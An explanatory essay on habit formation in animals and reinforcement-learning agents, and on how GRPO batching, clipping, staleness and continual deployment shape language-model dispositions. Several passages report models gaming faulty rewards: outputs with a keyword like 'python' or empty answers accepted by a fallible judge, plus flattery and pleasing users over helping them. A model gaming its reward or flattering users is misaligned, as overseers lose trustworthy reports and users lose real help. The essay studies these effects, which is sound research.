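A planner can also fail the devaluation test. Garrett et al. (2023) simulated learners that sort their experiences into separate hidden situations. A rat that treats the lever box and the place where the food made it ill as different situations may reasonably still expect good food from the lever. The simulated learners became insensitive to devaluation after overtraining, although they had no habit system.

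### Habits under time pressure

If people override their habits, hurrying them should make the habits visible. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and the other for about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When people had to respond quickly, the group with long practice pressed the old key more often. When they had more than 0.6 seconds, the two groups did equally well. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar bias towards overtrained behaviour in responses made after about 0.5 to 1 second. The bias had mostly disappeared in responses made after 2.5 to 3 seconds.

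However, a person who presses the old key still wants to be right. The mistake shows that practice made one response quick to prepare, not that the person would keep working for an outcome they didn't want. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* Two groups of nearly 30 people each had the same 1,440 training trials over six days and were then tested under the same time pressure. One group had to switch to a new response, and the other had to withhold its response when the outcome had lost its value. Time pressure revealed habits only in the group that had to switch.

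So the evidence for habits in the strict sense is much weaker in people than in rats. The evidence is fairly good for a narrower kind of habit that determines what a person does in the first half second and then gives way to a goal.

### Habits from repetition alone

In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig propose that habits don't need reward. In their computer model, taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to take it again in the same situation. The simplest rule of this kind is

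H ← H + α(c − H)

where H is the strength of the woman's habit of turning left at the corner, and c is 1 if she has just turned left and 0 if she hasn't. With α at 0.02, ten left turns in a row raise H from 0 to 0.18, and a hundred raise it to 0.87. The quality of the buns doesn't appear in the rule. It matters only indirectly, because good buns are why she kept turning left in the first place.

*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the main rival, the "model-free" account, in which a habit is a stored estimate of an action's value, built from past rewards. Both accounts explain why an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. On the model-free account, the stored value stays high until the rat presses the lever and gets the spoiled food. But the accounts imply different ways to break a habit. If habits are stored values, relearning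 the value should be enough, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains. A few bad buns would then stop the woman from turning left. If habits come from repetition, bad buns would weaken the habit only by giving her a reason to turn right, and she would have to turn right many times.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig supported their account with simulations that reproduced overtrained animals' insensitivity to devaluation and the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form. Experiments with people provide some direct support. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people were more likely to choose options they had chosen more often before, regardless of the reward those options had given, although reward had a larger effect. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also found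 a bias towards repeated behaviour that didn't depend on reward. As people repeated their actions, this bias reduced the influence of their goals.

A learner that acts and updates continually can form a habit by chance in this way. Suppose the two bakeries always give the same reward, and the woman turns left with probability H, starting at 50%. On average, an update doesn't change H, because the possible increase and decrease cancel. But a chance run of left turns makes further left turns more likely. With α at 0.1, after 1,000 walks she will almost certainly turn the same way nearly every time.

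If she updated H only after every 100 walks, setting it to the share of left turns among them, H would drift much less. After 1,000 walks, it would be within about 15 percentage points of 50% roughly two thirds of the time. But H would drift about as far if she updated it after every walk with α at 0.01. As with the three arrows, the size of the steps matters more than whether the learner updates in batches.

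An ordinary policy-gradient learner has no separate process that strengthens actions through repetition alone. Repeating an action that gives the expected reward strengthens it only if the baseline is too low, as in committal behaviour. If Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig are right about animals, the learner lacks one of the ways animals form habits, and overtraining may not affect it as it affects them.

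### A reinforced act that the learner avoids afterwards

Reinforcing an act can also leave a learner less inclined to repeat it. Peli Grietzer, who has written about shard theory, imagines a man who cares about mathematics, studies it every evening and knows little about drugs. Someone gives him ketamine, and he takes it before studying. The studying goes terribly, but he has a good time. His enjoyment reinforces taking ketamine before studying. But he also learns that ketamine ruins his studying, and because he cares about mathematics, he decides not to take it again.

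He only needs to predict how ketamine would affect an evening's work, not how it would change his values, whereas the agent that avoided blueberries had to foresee its own updates. Grietzer concludes that an agent can explore fairly freely without losing its existing values, because a single reinforcement usually creates only a weak tendency.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the prediction and the tendency change. Suppose the man's chance of taking ketamine on a given evening is

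P = 1/(1 + e^−(h − wk))

where h is the tendency that reinforcement has built, w is how much he cares about mathematics, and k is how firmly he believes that ketamine ruins his study, from 0 to 1. Let w be 6, and let h and k start at zero, so that he is equally likely to accept or refuse at first. Each dose adds a fixed amount to h and moves k a fixed share of the remaining way towards 1.

| Case | Added to h by each dose | k after one dose | Chance of another dose the next evening | Chance after 20 doses |
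|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick prediction | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3% | 98% |
| Slow prediction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48% | 99% |
| Very strong reward | 8 | 0.8 | 96% | Over 99% |

One bad evening is enough to make him avoid ketamine if prediction is quick. If it is slow, that evening hardly changes his chance of taking the drug, and he takes more doses while still learning what they do.

The last column shows a limit to the argument. The belief can't rise above 1, but the tendency keeps growing with every dose. After 13 doses, even the man with quick prediction would be more likely than not to take ketamine. His interest in mathematics protects him mainly by preventing those doses. After the first dose, he will wait about 75 evenings on average for the second, and the tendency may well fade by then.

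The man's interest in mathematics also has to be a goal. If he only had a habit of opening his textbook at eight o'clock, ketamine would be no obstacle, because he could still open the book. He also has to use what he knows when he chooses. The experiments with time pressure suggest that people do this well when they have a few seconds to think, and less well when they must respond at once.

### Fixed policies and stored experiences

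A batched learner has to wait before it can act on a new prediction. If the man's policy stayed fixed for 100 evenings, he would take about 50 doses before anything he learned could affect his choices. If he updated it every evening and learned to predict quickly, he would take about two.

The effect of the batch update depends on the step size. If all 50 doses count in full, h rises to 25 and he will take ketamine every evening. If the update uses the average over the 100 evenings, h rises only to 0.25 and k to 0.4, and his chance of taking ketamine falls to about 10%. A batched learner can therefore end up with the same aversion, but only after many more doses, which would be a serious difference if each dose did lasting harm.

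A learner can also sometimes use new information while its policy's parameters are fixed. An agent with a memory could detect early in an episode that its performance had dropped and avoid the cause for the rest of that episode, changing its behaviour before any update.

An off-policy learner could acquire a tendency from an act that it performed once and has avoided ever since. Suppose the man updates his policy every evening and refuses ketamine from the second evening on, but replays the first evening from a store of old experiences. If each replay had the same effect as another dose, 11 replays would return his chance of taking ketamine to 50%. DQN's first buffer replayed each stored step more than 11 times. Lin's filter would prevent this problem if it skipped every act that the current policy would choose less than 10% of the time.

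The example applies least to agents that learn only from reward, because Grietzer's argument requires a learner with both a separate prediction about mathematics and a goal to compare it with. DQN has neither, so it would learn to take ketamine if the evening gave more reward than an ordinary one. Replay would not strengthen this tendency without limit, because DQN's value estimate would stop rising once it matched what the evening was worth.

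### When the drug wins

Addiction is the obvious counterexample. In the last row of the table, a single dose strengthens the man's tendency to take the drug by more than his interest in mathematics can offset. Smaller rewards have the same effect if he takes the drug often enough, perhaps with friends on evenings when he isn't studying and has no reason to refuse.

It is less clear that addiction works by creating habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions. As a group, they still pressed less for alcohol when they had just drunk some, though individual rats differed in how their sensitivity changed over time. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment in which smokers who had smoked their fill kept responding to cues for tobacco. The smokers knew they would want cigarettes later, so they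 may have been pursuing a goal. De Wit and colleagues suggest that when people with compulsive disorders fail devaluation tests, the cause is weak control by goals rather than unusually strong habits.

A drug could therefore override an existing value in two ways. It could build a habit, so that the man takes it before he has thought about mathematics, or taking it could become a goal that he weighs against mathematics and prefers. In the second case, he would take the drug even if he knew exactly what it does to his work.

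### The potion experiment

Grietzer also proposed a test of his idea in an artificial agent. The agent first learns a game in which it earns reward for jumping high. The designers then add items that raise or lower how high it can jump. After some more training, they introduce green potions, which lower its jumps but multiply its reward by enough that it earns more overall. A jump of 10 might become a jump of 8 that counts one and a half times, for a reward of 12.

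Grietzer tentatively predicts that the agent will try green potions, receive more reward and then avoid them, because it already has a disposition against anything that lowers its jumps. He thinks the result might depend on which acts faster, this disposition or the reinforcement from the potion. He also suggests adding red potions, which raise the agent's jumps but lower its reward. An agent that encountered red potions first might form some representation of reward itself and then respond to green potions more like an agent that tries to maximise reward.

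When someone later asked about the results, Grietzer said he had not run the experiment but hoped to try something like it that year. Nobody appears to have published a version since.

The result would probably depend on the kind of agent. An agent that learns only from reward and keeps exploring should eventually drink green potions, because they give more reward. A more informative experiment would measure how long the agent avoids them, and compare agents that update after every jump, after large batches or from a replay buffer.

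Avoiding green potions wouldn't be enough to show that the agent had a goal of jumping high. It might avoid them out of habit, because earlier training would have rewarded it for staying away from items that lowered its jumps. To tell the difference, the designers could adapt the devaluation test by switching off reward and further policy updates, changing the green potions so that they raise jumps, and letting the agent observe the change. The agent should then start drinking them if it has the goal, but keep avoiding them if it has only the habit.

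## How language models are reinforced in batches

Language models usually learn by reinforcement from hundreds of answers at a time, rather than from each answer as it is produced. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the batch also supplies the baseline. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares the answers with one another, so it doesn't need to train a value estimate as PPO normally does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more answers per question than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

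### One training step

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models to solve mathematics problems in steps like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 64 questions while its weights stay fixed.
2. A checking program gives each of the 1,024 answers a reward, normally 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program turns the rewards for each question into advantages.
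4. It changes the weights after every 128 answers, so eight times in all, and then the model writes a new batch.

The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation cover only the answers to the same question. Suppose a group has eight answers, two of them correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

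Suppose a single parameter controls how likely the model is to show a trait in its answers. Because the advantages add up to zero, the push on that parameter is the sum of the advantages of the answers that show the trait.

| Trait | Correct answers with it | Wrong answers with it | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the result in a box | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Checks the result | 2 of 2 | 0 of 6 | +3.46 |
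| Starts with "Okay" | 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 | +2.31 |
| Draws a diagram | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| Guesses | 0 of 2 | 3 of 6 | −1.73 |

All eight answers put the result in a box, so the comparison gives boxing no net push. Checking appears only in the correct answers and gets the largest push. Starting with "Okay" gets a push too, though it may have had nothing to do with whether the answers were correct. Averaging over many questions cancels most of a chance push like this, as it did for arrow B, but the push towards checking remains if checking continues to be more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

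With raw rewards and no baseline, both correct answers would have reinforced boxing, as in committal behaviour. The comparison prevents this, but it also preserves bad habits that every answer shares. If a model flatters the user in 99.9% of its answers, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers contain one without flattery to compare with the rest.

The model also learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that such groups are common. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight answers contain no correct answer. The only correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when there are four.

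Credit assignment within an answer is crude. Every token (a word or part of a word) gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. An eligibility trace at least gives less credit to events long before the reward.

### The limit on reusing a batch

After the first of the eight updates, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. GRPO handles this in the same way as PPO, by comparing each token's probability under the new and old weights:

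ρ = πnew(token) / πold(token)

The update then increases the smaller of

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε at 0.2, once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely, that answer stops pushing it up. Once a token in a bad answer has become 20% less likely, that answer stops pushing it down. If the program made only one update per batch, ρ would always be 1 and clipping would never occur.

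### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues tested how much the reward itself contributes. They used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
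| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss is the most surprising case, because it carries no information about the answers. The model still improved when the researchers rewarded only one answer in a thousand at random, but it did not improve when they gave no rewards.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. About 61% of answers with code were correct, compared with only about 30% of those without it. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose as high as 95.6%. With rewards for correct answers, it also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary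 language.

Two further tests support this account. When the researchers made the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training. When they rewarded boxed answers only if the answers contained no Python, the boxing reward no longer helped.

The result did not carry over to most other models. Random and incorrect rewards left the Llama and OLMo models about the same or made them worse, though the plain Qwen2.5 models gained from incorrect rewards. Strengthening an existing habit helps only if the habit makes correct answers more likely. One version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its answers before training, but those answers were correct less often than its answers in words.

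### Why a coin toss might strengthen a habit

Under random rewards, any token is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage, so the average push should be zero. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping breaks this balance. Once a token has become more than 20% more likely, answers with positive advantages no longer push it up, but answers with negative advantages still push it down, so the average push is downwards. For a token that has become more than 20% less likely, the average push is upwards.

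A token that starts at a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%. A token that starts at 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so it never gets the downward push. It still gets the upward push if it falls below 68%. Over many updates, common tokens can therefore gain probability at the expense of rare ones.

The researchers removed clipping in three ways, two of which changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced a single update. Code use and accuracy then no longer rose reliably. If this explanation is right, the schedule of updates strengthened the habit of using code, because clipping only takes effect when a batch produces several updates. Models trained with GRPO would also be forming habits through repetition, much as Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed that animals do.

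Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they estimate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Turning clipping off often improved accuracy. They found that clipping makes the model's answers less varied, but that reducing variety doesn't reliably improve them.

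The factor of 17 is limited evidence against the explanation, because it compares the sizes of the two parts and ignores their directions. The ordinary part averages to zero under random rewards, so a small but consistent bias could dominate over many updates. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence, but Shao and colleagues found that such runs varied greatly with the random starting conditions and sometimes improved by chance. A habit can drift a long way by chance in a single run, as in the example of the two equally good bakeries.

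Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family. A Llama model that had learned from the answers of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training collapsed. With clipping, it made comparable gains. They suggest that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most answers are correct. They define the damage as the advantage that correct answers lose, which for n correct answers in a group of G is on average

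n(G − n)/G

For two correct answers out of eight, this is 1.5, the same as the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given them before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards therefore give correct answers no advantage on average. The formula may explain why weaker models fluctuate more, but it doesn't explain why any model improves.

Another possibility is that the models had seen the test problems before. Chen and colleagues cite work by Wu and others that found signs of this in Qwen's mathematics models. If so, random rewards might have strengthened memorised solutions. Chen and colleagues think memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller Qwen model that had probably seen the problems too didn't improve in the same way. When Shao and colleagues tested models on a 2025 competition, held after all the models' training data ended, rewards other than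 the one for correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Such small changes would be expected if the gains on older problems came from memorisation, but also if they came from a habit that helps mainly with easier problems.

The starting score may also have been too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the researchers who ran the original experiment, reports that adding an irrelevant passage to the prompt improved the untrained model's score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least outscore the untrained one given simple prompt changes.

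In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues still attribute the result to clipping, and they add that such large gains do not necessarily reflect a real improvement in capability. Their best-supported finding, and the most important one here, is that a disposition from earlier training became much more common although the reward did not favour it. The disposition seems to have been narrow. Before reinforcement, the model used code when the researchers changed the numbers in a familiar problem, but stopped when they retold the problem as a different story. This looks more like a habit triggered by a familiar kind of question than a goal of getting the answer right.

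### When a faulty reward favours a trait

A reward that consistently favours the wrong trait has a different effect from a random reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they had a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the checker accepted wrong answers with the feature only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

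The damage could be predicted from how much advantage the feature gave an answer and how often the model already produced the feature. Frequency matters because GRPO trains the model only on its own outputs, so a feature that never appears has no effect, like the bandit's better arm.

Chance can therefore decide the outcome even in large batches. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, ten runs used the same fallible judge but had different random starting conditions. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and this behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. Although the rule for giving rewards was the same in every run, the models happened to try different answers and so received different rewards, which led to very different lasting behaviour.

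### Training on slightly outdated answers

Waiting for a whole batch wastes time because some answers are much longer than others, so many systems train *asynchronously*. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how some computers write answers continuously while others update the weights as soon as they have enough finished answers, then send the new weights to the computers writing answers. An answer's *staleness* is the number of updates between the weights used to start writing it and the weights it helps to change.

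*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates that occur while the model is writing an answer from those that occur while the finished answer waits in a store. Long answers accumulate more staleness during writing. A system that discards the stalest answers may therefore discard a disproportionate share of the answers to hard problems, which need to be longer. The model would then get less reinforcement for whatever it does only on hard problems, such as trying a second method when the first one fails.

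Differences in problem difficulty can also make stale answers look worse than they are. *DORA* (2026) reports that fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one update old 55.6% of the time. The older answers were 47% longer, and the gap in correctness disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. But this comparison doesn't measure what the model learns from the answers.

Learning from old answers again requires the ratio ρ. Suppose a model used to begin 10% of its answers with a guess and now does so only 1% of the time. When an old answer begins with a guess, the ratio for that choice is 0.1, so the answer has a tenth of its usual effect on it. Like Lin's filter, this weighting limits how much stored answers can bring back old habits.

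The correction becomes unreliable for long answers if the program applies it to the whole answer at once. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new weights, the ratio for the entire answer is about 21,000, so that answer would outweigh the rest of the batch. Clipping each token's ratio separately avoids this, but *Stale but Stable* (2026) finds that a fixed clipping range makes training increasingly fragile as staleness grows. A narrow range discards too much useful data, while a wide one allows the stalest tokens the same large ratios as fresh ones.

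*GAC* (2026) measured the effect of staleness on accuracy. At a staleness of 16 updates, ordinary GRPO did clearly worse on reasoning tests than training on fresh answers, and at 32 its training collapsed. With a correction that controls how closely successive updates align, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 53.7% at a staleness of 16, against 53.8% with fresh answers. Other methods designed for old data scored 4 to 5 points lower.

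A little staleness seems to do little harm, and some methods tolerate a lot of it. None of these results shows whether asynchronous training produces different habits or goals from synchronous training when both reach the same accuracy.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Before reinforcement, a model has usually learned from text that people or other models wrote. Further training on selected examples of such text is called *supervised fine-tuning*. This can teach a new task quickly, but the model may lose abilities it had before.

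Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a larger model on picking up objects with a simulated robot arm. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on unrelated tasks. Among models that did equally well on the new task, GRPO left performance on the unrelated tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning usually reduced it, most sharply after training on mathematics.

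The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from its original behaviour. The researchers measured this with the *KL divergence*,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

which is zero when the distributions p and q give every answer y the same probability. In a small experiment with images of digits, this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%. The size of the changes to the weights was a much poorer predictor.

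An example shows why on-policy reinforcement might keep a model close to its original policy. Suppose the model has two correct methods for a problem, A and B, and also makes mistakes. The last column gives the KL divergence from the original policy, with the new policy as p.

| Policy | Method A | Method B | Mistakes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Closest policy without mistakes | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.51 |
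| Supervised training on method B only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.61 |
| Ordinary policy gradient, at 99% correct | 88% | 11% | 1% | 0.59 |

If the model keeps only its correct answers, A remains twice as common as B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of policy-gradient training ends at this closest policy. In the example, small steps along the ordinary average gradient end near it, but with A more than twice as common as B, because more common answers get more reinforcement. Supervised training moves the model towards whatever answers its examples contain, which can take it much further from where it started.

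The same reasoning suggests that, among equally rewarded dispositions, on-policy training tends to keep the ones the model already has and often strengthens the most common one. If a model starts with both a shortcut and a sound method, and both always earn the reward, its earlier training may matter more than the reward in determining which one lasts.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a rival explanation. Reinforcement pushes the model away from wrong answers as well as towards right ones, and Lai and others, in work published at about the same time, attributed the reduced forgetting to the push away from wrong answers. On the science task, a version of reinforcement that used only correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence, though from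 a single task, that learning from the model's own answers matters more than learning from wrong ones.

Limiting forgetting doesn't require a model to learn from its own answers either. In the digit experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement did. Supervised training on answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement matched the reinforced model. Forgetting seems to depend on the distribution the model ends up with, and on-policy training is one way to keep that distribution close to the original.

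Reinforcement can also damage old abilities. Gupta and Joshi report that a small Llama model's score on a general science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9 when errors in the reward went uncorrected. Shenfeld and colleagues used moderate-sized models and did not test learning from the model's own outdated answers, which is how asynchronous systems learn. They also cannot fully explain why larger changes in a model's behavior on a new task should damage its performance on old ones.

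The old tasks tested knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following. None was designed to detect a change in values, and a model can keep its knowledge of chemistry while becoming more willing to deceive. The results therefore don't establish that values from earlier training would survive on-policy reinforcement as well as those abilities did.

### Updating models while people use them

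Most models stop learning when their developers release them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this the train-then-fix approach and argue against it in *Position*, a conference paper on deployed reinforcement learning. They focus on systems that still receive a usable reward after release, such as a shop's recommendation system that can be rewarded when people buy what it recommends. They argue that the best system never stops learning if the world is too complex for any policy the system could reach to remain the best forever.

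They give four reasons why a fixed policy falls behind. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when recommendations change what people like. The surroundings also change for other reasons, its designers change what they want from it, and some situations never came up in training.

One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers as they type. It handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether people accept its suggestions, using a policy-gradient method. Its developers release a new version, collect responses to it and update it again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues report that one resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

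If that 28% is a relative increase and the traffic was comparable, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model mostly stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected. This measured change in behaviour is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the model was pursuing useful code, pursuing acceptance, or just withholding suggestions in situations that resembled earlier rejections. To find out, the developers would need cases in which people readily accept bad code.

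Cursor Tab learns continually but in batches. At its daily rate, it handles 25 to 33 million requests in each cycle, though the developers may not use all of them for training. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers is closer to online learning. It updates its value estimates from real-time results, and each match affects later ones by moving a driver. Behdin and colleagues credit the system with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Neither case is evidence about values in a general-purpose assistant, since both systems perform narrow tasks with rewards that are easy to count.

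The main safety objection to updating a policy after release is that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly beforehand, whereas later updates might undo the behavior they tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe either, because its performance declines as the world changes and people must then step in. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. They add that a system that keeps learning could adapt to new safety rules.

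Their reply is more convincing about performance than about values. A fixed model may get worse at its job as the world changes, but its dispositions stay the same. Updates that teach a model to respect a new rule could also teach it to break that rule to please users, if users reward that more often. Whether continual learning makes a system safer therefore depends on what the live reward measures.

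A model can move far from the original even if each update keeps it close to the previous version. If each batch can make a behaviour at most 20% more common, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers could reach 50% after 22 batches, which at two hours each is less than two days. On-policy training may always find the solution nearest to the current model, but the current model changes with every update. Developers could also limit the distance from the original model, though this would slow down useful changes too.

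A fixed model's dispositions persist because nothing changes its weights, so their persistence doesn't show that they would survive further learning. Continual updating would at least test whether they would. A developer could update copies of the same model from live use, some after every few answers and others after large batches, and regularly test the copies on choices where pleasing users conflicts with helping them. If one schedule preserved the original preference longer at the same reward, that would be direct evidence about how stable values are.
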